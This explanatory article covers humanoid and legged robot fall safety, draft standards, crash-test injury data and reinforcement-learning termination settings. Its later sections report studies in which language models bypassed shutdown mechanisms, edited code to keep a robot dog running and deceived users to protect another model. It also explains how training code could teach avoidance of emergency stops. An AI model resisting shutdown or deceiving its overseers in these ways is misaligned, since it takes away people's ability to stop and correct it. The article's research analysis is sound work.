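Users of the RBQ, a four-legged robot made by the South Korean company Rainbow Robotics, should allow a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors, according to the company's *Emergency Stop Procedures*. The RBQ may stop or cut its motor power automatically when it detects a fall, runs low on battery or receives a stop command. Cutting the power is less dangerous than on a humanoid, because a four-legged body is close to the ground and has a foot near each corner. But a robot this low can't do much of the work that Digit does on high shelves.

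Wheels could also avoid the problem. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels. Agility Robotics' *Humanoid Robots* argues that a robot has to be dynamically stable to work in narrow spaces and lift heavy objects high.

This may be less of a constraint than Agility suggests. A 129 kg wheeled robot might have a base 0.5 m long and its centre of mass in the middle, 1 m above the floor. If it held 22.7 kg at a height of 2 m and half a metre in front of its centre, the combined centre of mass would still be about 0.18 m behind the front edge of the base. The robot could brake at 1.5 m/s² without tipping, slowing from 1 m/s to a stop within about a third of a metre, and could then lose power without falling. Steeper floors, faster movements or heavier loads would require a bigger base. But for many jobs on a flat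 warehouse floor, a wheeled robot could probably do the same work without needing to sit down when people approach.

### What Agility has shown so far

Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours, and the company now works in nine customer facilities. This record shows that Digit can do useful work for long periods, but it is little evidence of whether Digit 5 can protect people, because earlier models worked behind barriers. Agility does not seem to have published how often those models fell, which would help show how much a nearby worker would depend on the new safety system.

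Most of the evidence for Digit 5 comes from Agility's own description and video. 凤凰网 reports that early access is due in the first half of 2027 and commercial sales at the end of that year. Agility has more than $300 million in orders, but they depend on the robot meeting its specifications and delivery dates.

Agility's schedule for a cooperatively safe humanoid has already slipped. In March 2026, the company was "on track" to deliver one that year. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reported that its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, had a first prototype in the laboratory and was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027.

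The same month, the company's co-founder Damion Shelton told a US Senate subcommittee that safety often lags behind technical ability. He said the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton, 2026, *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). For Digit 5, the most useful data would be how often it fails to detect people, how long it takes to sit, and how often it falls while sitting down.

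Certification is also incomplete. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its accredited inspection laboratory would check Digit's safety software, AI and protection against hacking before an outside agency decided on final certification. Neither company appears to have announced a final certificate since. Deploid, a robot directory, lists a November 2025 headline about an "OSHA-Recognized Safety Approval" for Agility, but that was ten months before Digit 5 launched. The standards for the NVIDIA inspection cover control system reliability and the use of AI in safety functions. The standard for robots that balance, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft.

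## What draft standards and injury data say

No published international safety standard yet covers robots that stay upright by moving. Members of the standards body ISO proposed one in 2025, and MTA, a British manufacturing association, explained the gap in a notice. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes such robots. ISO 10218, for industrial arms, doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't apply in factories.

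Prather and Keller found one national standard whose scope doesn't exclude legged robots, the American R15.08-1. But its stability tests only cover loads that are too heavy or too far from the robot's base.

According to Prather and Keller, most safety standards require that a robot not create undue hazards by becoming unstable, and that its efforts to stay stable not make existing hazards worse. A robot pushed toward someone 0.65 m away may be unable to meet both requirements.

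Ratings based on dangerous failures per hour, like the one for Digit's safety controller, work for a stop circuit. But a recovery step can break someone's shin while every component is working, and the injury would not count as a failure. Prather and Keller point to self-driving cars, where ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but handle a situation badly. For now, they write, the manufacturer alone must prove that a balancing robot is safe enough.

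### The draft standard for balancing robots

The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO defines an industrial environment as a workplace that bars or restricts public access. The draft also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control.

Digit in a warehouse would therefore be covered, but most of the robots in the filmed incidents would not. They were performing for the public, and people were steering some of them with joysticks.

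In mid-2026 the document was a committee draft, and ISO does not appear to have announced a later stage by early December. The next version, a draft international standard, needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, according to ISO's monthly update (2026). A final draft then needs the same level of approval. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, gives a three-year timeline that began in July 2025, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. In January 2026, a European committee began work on adopting the standard, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

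### How the IEEE group would test balance

Prather and Keller's study group recommends agreeing on ways to measure stability first, then using them to set safety thresholds. One candidate measure is the capture point. Most measures describe only the robot's current stability, so the group also wants ones that predict whether a planned movement will leave the robot stable. A robot could monitor these measures while it works and switch to a safer mode if they show that it is becoming less stable.

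These measures describe the robot and not its surroundings. The robot in the earlier example has its capture point above its foot until someone pushes it, so it looks stable even though the only spot where it could catch itself is occupied.

The group's six sample tests have the same limitation, since none of them puts a bystander where the robot's recovery step would land. In one, testers push a standing robot and record the largest force it withstands and how long it takes to recover. In another, they make it fall and measure the impact forces and its final pose. A third involves a person, who hands the robot something or is guided by it. A robot that lunges hard to stay upright could do very well in the push test. Testers could repeat that test with a dummy 0.65 m away and measure the force on the dummy from the step and any fall.

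The group suggests testing whether the robot can fall in a predetermined direction after a disturbance. Honda's researchers did something similar with the small NAO robot and dolls. The group acknowledges that nobody can test every combination of task, surroundings and disturbance, and that good test results don't prove that a robot will do well at real work.

It also outlines a safety zone around the robot. The zone's radius equals the robot's height, about 1.6 m for an average humanoid, and its shape depends on how the robot is moving. When someone enters, the robot keeps both feet on the ground and avoids large steps. It holds a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power.

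Leaning away from the person could also help if the robot is pushed toward them. Suppose the robot from the earlier example stands with its centre of mass 5 cm behind its ankles, assuming its heels extend that far. A push that moves it toward the person at 0.8 m/s puts the capture point 0.19 m ahead of the ankles, just short of the toes at 0.2 m, so in the pendulum model the robot doesn't have to step. A harder push would force it to step or fall, and a push from the front would topple it backward more easily, which is a problem if someone is behind it.

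The group also proposes grading robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything immediately |
| 1 | Brakes the joints |
| 2 | Curls up to reduce the area it endangers, regardless of its surroundings |
| 3 | Looks at its surroundings, then moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can |
| 4 | Always moves in such a way that a failure or power loss won't endanger people nearby |

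Most of the learned fall policies resemble level 2 at best, because they shape the landing without using information about where people are. Digit 5 is designed to respond to people before anything goes wrong, but Agility hasn't shown that a power failure in mid-stride would be harmless, as level 4 requires. Level 4 would be very hard for any walking robot to reach in a crowd, because there may be no direction it can fall without hitting someone.

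### Robots in homes and public places

A robot at a festival or in a kitchen would come under ISO 13482 instead. The 2014 edition requires designers to minimize overturning and falling due to failures or foreseeable misuse. Prather and Keller note that the standard refers to wheelchair tests for this, which don't cover machines that balance themselves or take steps.

A revised standard for service robots in homes and businesses was in its final approval phase in mid-2026, according to ISO. It considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticizes the draft for lacking binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for hazards that arise from how people and robots affect each other.

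A test of the robot alone would miss hazards like the one that gave a man a bloody nose when he grabbed a falling G1. Lee also asks whose way of walking a standard should treat as normal, since older people are among the main intended users of care robots but have little say in drafting the rules. The answer affects how much time a standard assumes people need to get clear of a falling robot.

ISO cannot enforce its standards, but governments can give them legal weight. In the European Union, Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482* links the revision to the Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The directive requires machinery to be stable enough not to overturn or fall in use, and to be anchored if its shape doesn't make it stable enough. A walking robot can't be anchored, so its maker has to argue that active balance is an adequate substitute.

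China, where most of the filmed incidents took place, is at an earlier stage. A draft government plan proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including some on safety and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

### Who decides what comes first

None of the published material on these standards explicitly ranks people's safety, the robot's balance and its hardware. ISO circulates committee drafts only within the technical committee, so any ranking in ISO 25785-1 is not yet public.

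ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing the risks of machinery, implicitly ranks people above hardware. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, so a broken gearbox doesn't count. It also sets a strict order for remedies. Designers should first make the machine itself safer, then add safeguards, and only then rely on warnings.

Prather and Keller's group asked in a survey how a robot should weigh risks to itself against risks to people nearby. A common view among the fifty responses was that human safety comes before everything else. How the robot should rank itself against other objects could depend on context, or on what a person tells it to protect.

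This ranks people above hardware but leaves the choice between stepping and falling to the manufacturer's risk assessment. Two companies could follow the same method and reach opposite conclusions if one expects bystanders to be alert adults and the other expects children.

The result also depends on whether managers listen to the people who assess the risks. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure rejected several safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports his allegations that Figure fired him days after his most direct written complaints, and that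 he had warned executives the robots could fracture a human skull. The complaint says that the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in testing to fracture a skull, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*.

Figure has said it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that the allegations are false. No ruling on them appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The reported claims are about the robots' strength, not recovery steps. A court could also decide whether the dismissal was lawful without deciding how dangerous the robots are.

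### How fast a robot may touch someone

Some robot arms are allowed to touch the people they work with. ISO set contact limits for them in a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, and has since moved most of its requirements into ISO 10218-2:2025, according to the companion standard, ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025). The limits are based on the onset of pain, which takes much less force than breaking a bone. For the shin, the 2016 limit is 130 newtons for sustained pressure and 260 newtons for a brief impact.

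To turn a force into a speed, the specification treats the struck body part as a spring with stiffness k. The highest permitted speed is

v = F/√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.

Here F is the force limit, m_R is the moving mass of the robot and m_H is the body mass behind the struck part. For the lower leg, the stiffness k is 60,000 newtons per metre and m_H is 75 kg. If the robot's swinging leg acts like a 5 kg mass, the speed limit is about 0.5 m/s. If the moving mass is only that of a 2 kg foot, the limit is about 0.8 m/s.

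The recovery step in the earlier example averages 2.2 m/s, roughly three to four and a half times these pain limits, so a robot that kept to them could not take the step. The foot would also be moving faster than average when it hit the person. If it starts and ends at rest and follows a standard smooth path, its toes reach a shin 0.65 m away at about 3.7 m/s.

The comparison is only a rough guide, because ISO 10218 covers working adults in places that exclude the public, and its contact limits were developed for robot arms on stable bases. Prather and Keller warn against applying those limits to accidental contact with bystanders, and note that nobody knows what the limits for humanoids should be.

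### What the crash tests found

Crash tests provide evidence about injury instead of pain. Paez Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled mobility device into dummies representing a man of average size and a child of about three to five. The machine weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a dummy riding on it. These are the estimated injury risks:

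| Injury | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, serious head injury | Very low | Very low | 14% |
| Child, serious neck injury | Not significant | Not significant | 20% |
| Child, serious chest injury | Not significant | Not significant | 32% (60 kg) or 51% (133 kg) |
| Adult, broken shinbone (133 kg) | 8% | 15% | 33% |

The two EPFL researchers conclude that keeping the impact speed below 1.5 m/s can reduce injury risks to below 5%. Their results support this for serious injuries but not for broken shinbones, which they class as moderate injuries. The shinbone figures matter most for a recovery step, because the robot's foot is likely to hit an adult's shin. The risk is even higher for many people, including women over 70, for whom the researchers estimate it is 1.89 times as high.

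The 1.5 m/s is also a relative speed. If an adult walks toward the robot at that speed, the robot has no allowance left for its own movement.

A recovery foot moving at 2.2 m/s is between the two higher test speeds, and one moving at 3.7 m/s is faster than both. But the machine that hit the adult dummy weighed 133 kg, while a robot's foot and lower leg weigh a few kilograms. In the researchers' model of head impacts, extra mass made little difference above 20 kg, but the risk dropped considerably below 10 kg. A foot may therefore do less damage than the table suggests, unless the robot's weight comes down on the person. However, a narrow metal toe concentrates the force on a smaller area than a bumper does.

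For a child, the fall may do more harm than the collision. In the pendulum example, the robot's body is moving at about 1.2 m/s when its foot lands. At that speed, the tests showed little risk of serious injury from the collision. But when the dummies fell and hit the ground, 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy and 1 of 3 with the adult dummy indicated a more than 50% chance of a serious head injury. This happened at low collision speeds too. The dummies couldn't try to keep their balance as people do, so the tests don't show how often a collision would knock someone down.

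Softer surfaces would help in either case. In the model, a rubber covering reduced peak head acceleration by up to 82% compared with hard plastic. Prather and Keller found that all but two of the humanoid makers they surveyed use hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

A robot's fall can be more dangerous to a bystander than its recovery step. A step of 0.65 m would not reach a child standing 1.2 m away, but in the rod model of a G1, the top of the falling robot hits the child at 4.9 m/s and a height of about 0.5 m. That is close to the height at which the test machine struck the child's chest, and the tests found a risk of serious chest injury of at least 32% at only 3.1 m/s. The effective mass at the tip of a falling rod is a third of the rod's mass, or about 12 kg for a G1, so the first impact could be milder than 4.9 m/s suggests, but the robot may then land on the child.

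## Does learning to stay upright amount to self-preservation?

A robot that steps into someone to avoid falling can look as if it is putting its own survival first. Some AI researchers argue that machines will protect themselves even if nobody programs them to, because a machine that is broken or switched off can't achieve its goals. Self-preservation would then be an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps achieve other goals. If a balance policy worked this way, it might resist an emergency stop as well as a fall.

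### Three theories and their assumptions

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One is self-protection. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), roboticists often tell nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!", but this overlooks the robot's incentive to stay on.

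The argument applies to systems that choose the actions most likely to achieve a goal and can predict the effects of those actions. It does not apply to a chess program that considers only the moves on the board, because the program cannot predict that being unplugged would stop it from winning.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a related theorem. They model the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the system can never leave. They define the power of a state s as

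POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in the state, V(s) is the most discounted reward the system could collect starting there, γ is the discount and E is an average over possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2. A state where the system can either stay forever or move to one other permanent state has a power of 2/3.

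Suppose a robot can end up standing by the door, standing by the window, sitting or switched off, and each state has a different reward. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of the 24 ways to assign four rewards to these states. In the other 18, a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. With 999 alternatives instead of three, shutdown would be best in one assignment in 1,000.

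The general theorem also counts reward assignments. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates it, an action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal if those options include a copy of what the alternative offers and the robot can't reach the same states some other way.

The theorem assumes an optimal policy and a finite world that the system can observe completely. The result about shutdown also assumes that the system doesn't discount later rewards and that shutdown is permanent. The result therefore applies less to a robot that someone will switch on again. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers don't choose rewards at random. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

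Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot aims to do what is best for a human. It has a plan worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan without giving the human a chance to stop it, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the plan or switches the robot off.

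Suppose the plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting immediately is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 8 if the human always decides correctly, so the robot gains 6 by leaving the switch alone. In general the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[U·π(U)] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

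If the human instead makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 8 − 14q. The robot does better by bypassing the switch when q is above 43%. A robot that is certain its plan is worth 2 does better by bypassing the switch at any error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), too much uncertainty makes a robot inefficient because it defers to the human too often.

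A balance policy doesn't fit this game because it has no estimate of what people want and can't wait for permission during a 0.3-second recovery step.

### Why balance looks like self-preservation

In training, a fall ends all later reward, so staying upright helps with almost any task the robot does on its feet. The policy can therefore learn to avoid falling without an explicit reward for preserving its body. If Unitree deleted the bonus for staying "alive" from its public code, a G1 that fell would still lose 150 in reward instead of 165, so about 91% of the incentive would remain.

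A robot can learn to keep its balance purely as a means to an end. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward for a fixed time, and gave one version the time remaining as an input. That version learned to hop efficiently, then throw itself forward and fall just before the end, because this gained it a little extra distance and a fall that late lost it almost no reward.

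Turner's theorem requires the policy to be optimal but not to plan. In the simulator, a fall is a terminal state, and training favours policies that avoid it. So a policy could have learned to stay upright for instrumental reasons even if it doesn't plan ahead.

### Why it is closer to a reflex

Designers usually also reward staying upright directly. This can produce a policy that balances to collect the bonus and neglects its task. When Pardo and colleagues trained the hopping robot without a clock and without discounting later rewards, it learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for being alive. Negative rewards can instead make an early fall the best outcome, so training doesn't give a robot a general attachment to its own survival.

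The incentive also covers only a short period. At 50 cycles a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 10 seconds away counts for about 0.7% of its full value. Suppose someone will reach the off switch in 10 seconds, and being switched off would reduce the robot's reward by 165. Preventing the shutdown is worth about 1.1 now, less than the reward for a single cycle of walking. Preventing a fall half a second away that would lose the same amount of reward is worth about 128.

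Even this calculation happens only during training, when a second function, the critic, estimates future reward. The robot normally runs without the critic. Its policy doesn't predict what will happen, so it doesn't meet Omohundro's condition.

The policy also does not represent being switched off, which Unitree's public training code never simulates. Nothing in the policy's inputs indicates that someone is about to cut the power, and the policy stops issuing commands once the power is off.

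The evidence therefore favours calling balance a reflex, which training produced partly because staying upright helps the robot do other things. The "instinct for self-preservation" that Xu and colleagues gave a G1 is like a blink, which protects the eye without any plan to keep it safe. Such a reflex can still break someone's shin, but it gives the robot no reason to avoid the person holding the emergency stop.

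### How training code could teach a robot to avoid its off switch

A small change to the training code could give it one. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, the documentation of a widely used interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two ways for an episode to end. A fall is a termination and a time limit is a truncation. They give the learning algorithm different targets for the value of the last cycle:

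- termination: r
- truncation: r + γV

Here r is the reward in that cycle and V is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. If the G1 earns 1.65 per cycle, V is 165. The target is 1.65 after a fall, but 1.65 + 0.99 × 165 = 165 after a time-out. Unlike a time-out, a fall therefore eliminates the robot's future reward.

The reason for this difference is technical. Engineers use time limits to give the robots varied experience, and the policy doesn't know how much time is left. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the critic can learn to predict falls but not time-outs, so counting a time-out as the end of all reward can make its estimates worse. When Pardo and colleagues corrected for this, a robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

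According to mjlab's *Terminations*, the setting `time_out=True` marks a condition as a truncation. Without it, the software treats the ending as a failure, as in the page's example of a fall. Isaac Orbit, another robot-training package, uses the same kind of flag. If an engineer added an emergency stop to a simulation and forgot the flag, the algorithm would treat being stopped as a failure, just like falling.

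Suppose a simulated operator presses the stop button half the time when the robot crosses a certain patch of floor, and walking around the patch lowers the robot's reward by 20. If the code treats the stop as a fall, crossing lowers the reward by about 82 on average, so training favours the detour. If the code treats the stop as a time-out, the robot loses no reward by crossing and walks straight across. If it had a camera, a robot trained the first way might learn to move away from someone reaching for the button.

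Even if the code treated random stops as falls, the robot would learn little avoidance from them, because nothing it did would change its chance of being stopped. One stop every 20 seconds on average would lower the value of walking from 165 to about 150.

Designers sometimes want a robot to learn avoidance. URBAN-SIM's *Termination Conditions* describes a wheeled robot for which a collision counts as a failure, which encourages it to keep its distance from obstacles. Reaching the goal also ends the episode without counting as a time-out, so whether this kind of ending is bad for the robot depends on how much reward the robot gains or loses.

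If operators press the stop button whenever a robot lunges at someone, treating the stop as a fall would discourage lunging. But it would also encourage anything else that prevents a stop, such as staying out of the operator's sight. Penalizing the lunge itself and treating the stop as a time-out is safer.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty between these two extremes. Like Constraints as Terminations, the method multiplies future reward by a factor below 1 after a violation:

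α = exp(−λc)

where c is the size of the violation and λ sets how strict the rule is. If λc is 0.1, the robot loses about 10% of its future reward. For an emergency stop, any α below 1 would still teach some avoidance.

An emergency stop can make a humanoid robot collapse. If the simulation continues after the button press, the robot soon passes the tilt limit and the code records a fall, so the episode has to end at the press to keep the stop neutral. If a stop and a fall happen in the same cycle, Gymnasium's formula removes all future reward, whereas the formula in *Bridging the Gap* keeps it.

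Crediting a robot with the reward it would have earned resembles a 2015 AI safety proposal by Stuart Armstrong, in which designers compensate a system for any reward it loses by being interrupted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a limit of related work on shutdown, which at best makes a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a robot has no reason to keep the switch working, even though it has no reason to disable it.

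The compensation also has to be accurate. If the critic overestimates future reward by 10%, being stopped is worth about 16 more units of reward than continuing to walk, and training would encourage the robot to get itself stopped.

### Interruptions that don't end the episode

An operator may also briefly take control and then let the robot continue. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), asked what a robot learns from such interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it has more incentive to stay indoors.

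They also give a numerical example with a discount factor of 0.5. A robot can stay in one place and earn 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8, or it can also use a second place and earn 1 per step, for a total of 2. If an operator interrupts it in the second place at least half the time, the second option is worth at most 1.75, so a robot that takes the interruptions into account stays in the first place.

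Whether a robot learns this depends on the algorithm. Two standard ones, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value Q of taking an action in a given state. They use these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q of any action in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ · (the Q of the action the robot actually takes next)

If an operator forces the robot to take a bad action, that action lowers Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, while Sarsa may not. They fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the target with one the robot's own policy would have chosen.

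The proofs assume that there are finitely many states and that the robot can get from any state to any other. Some interruptions also have to fail early in training so that the robot can explore. If an interruption makes a humanoid collapse and it can't get up, the assumption that it can reach every state no longer holds.

Most walking robots learn with a different algorithm, PPO, which *Bridging the Gap* calls the de facto standard for legged robots. PPO adjusts the policy directly, using only actions the current policy has just taken. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all algorithms that search for a policy in this way are easy to make safely interruptible.

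*Bridging the Gap* gets another algorithm, SAC, to perform as well as PPO. SAC's target uses an action drawn from the current policy, much like the repaired version of Sarsa. But this version of SAC also adds up the rewards the robot received over several steps, so if an operator took over during those steps, the interruption could still lower the target.

None of this matters for a robot that stops learning before it leaves the simulator, because real emergency stops can't change its policy. But *Bridging the Gap* recommends SAC partly because it could let robots keep learning on real hardware, where people would interrupt them regularly. Engineers would then need to label every interruption correctly, or leave those moments out of training and check that the omission doesn't introduce its own bias.

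### Tests that would separate a reflex from a drive

A policy can't avoid a shutdown that none of its inputs reveal. To test for a self-preservation drive, engineers would have to give the policy an input that could reveal the shutdown in advance, such as camera images or a signal that changes two seconds before the motors switch off. The robot should be standing steadily during the test, so that it has no need to correct its balance.

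| Test | If balance is a reflex | If the policy has a drive to survive |
|---|---|---|
| A signal warns that the motors will soon switch off | No change until the power goes | The robot acts early to prevent it |
| Someone holds the robot upright while another person reaches for the switch | Same resistance as when nobody reaches for it | Stronger resistance |
| The robot faces a threat that never occurred in training | No response until it starts to tip | It keeps away from the threat |
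| The robot learns to avoid one stop button, and engineers then replace it with a different one | It has to learn again | It avoids the new one immediately |

In the second test, comparing the robot's resistance across trials matters more than whether it resists at all, because a balance policy may resist any grip that makes the robot lean, as the robots on ropes may have done. The holder would have to apply the same force at the same place each time, so that only the other person's movement changes.

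The last test addresses a weakness in the first. If the training code treated a stop as a fall, the robot may act early because it has learned to associate one signal with lost reward. That would be a safety problem but not evidence of a general drive for self-preservation. A system with such a drive should recognize different ways of being switched off and find new ways to prevent them.

Engineers could also easily test the effect of the training code. They could train two copies of a policy in a simulation with the patch of floor described above, changing only the `time_out` setting, and count how often each takes the detour. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for a walking robot.

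### What tests on language models show

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can detect that someone is about to switch them off. Palisade Research reported in September 2025 that several of them sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, according to BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that this behavior differed greatly between models and depended strongly on wording. Even when the instructions explicitly prohibited interference, some models interfered in up to 97% of trials.

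These results don't necessarily mean that the models value their own survival. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a Palisade test environment. It attributed the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown came first. This fits Omohundro's argument that a system avoids shutdown to complete its task.

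*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported on a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. Self-preservation alone doesn't explain that behaviour, because the model at risk was a different one.

In its *Technical Report*, Palisade Research also tested a language model that controlled a robot dog patrolling a room. The model received images from the dog's camera and issued movement commands. When it saw a person press a button labelled as the dog's shutdown switch, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the relevant code. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials, the true rate for the real robot could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but did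 not eliminate it.

This doesn't show that a balance policy would do the same. The language model could read the button's label, work out that a shutdown would end the patrol, and edit software. A typical balance policy has no such information and can only move the joints. The software that moved the dog's legs would presumably have carried out the same commands from a person with a joystick.

But a humanoid could have both a language model that decides where to go and a balance policy that moves the legs. If the language model sent the robot away from someone holding the stop control, the balance policy would carry out the command as usual. Engineers therefore need to run shutdown tests on the whole robot, even if its balance policy passes by itself.

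### Asimov's order

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from the 1942 story "Runaround", put self-protection last. A robot must not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that rule, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of those rules. An order to shut down therefore takes priority over the robot's survival.

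Balance isn't only a matter of self-preservation, the subject of Asimov's Third Law, because the First Law would forbid the robot to fall onto a bystander as well as to step into one. The First Law could even justify a short delay in shutting down after someone presses the stop button, so that the robot can put down its raised foot and sit.

A delay like this differs from resistance to shutdown because the designers chose it in advance and limited how long it can last, though the two could look alike for a second or two. A Category 1 stop works this way if a separate safety controller cuts the power when the time runs out, whether or not the balance policy has finished. Software that learns, including a language model that can edit code, must not be able to alter or override that controller.
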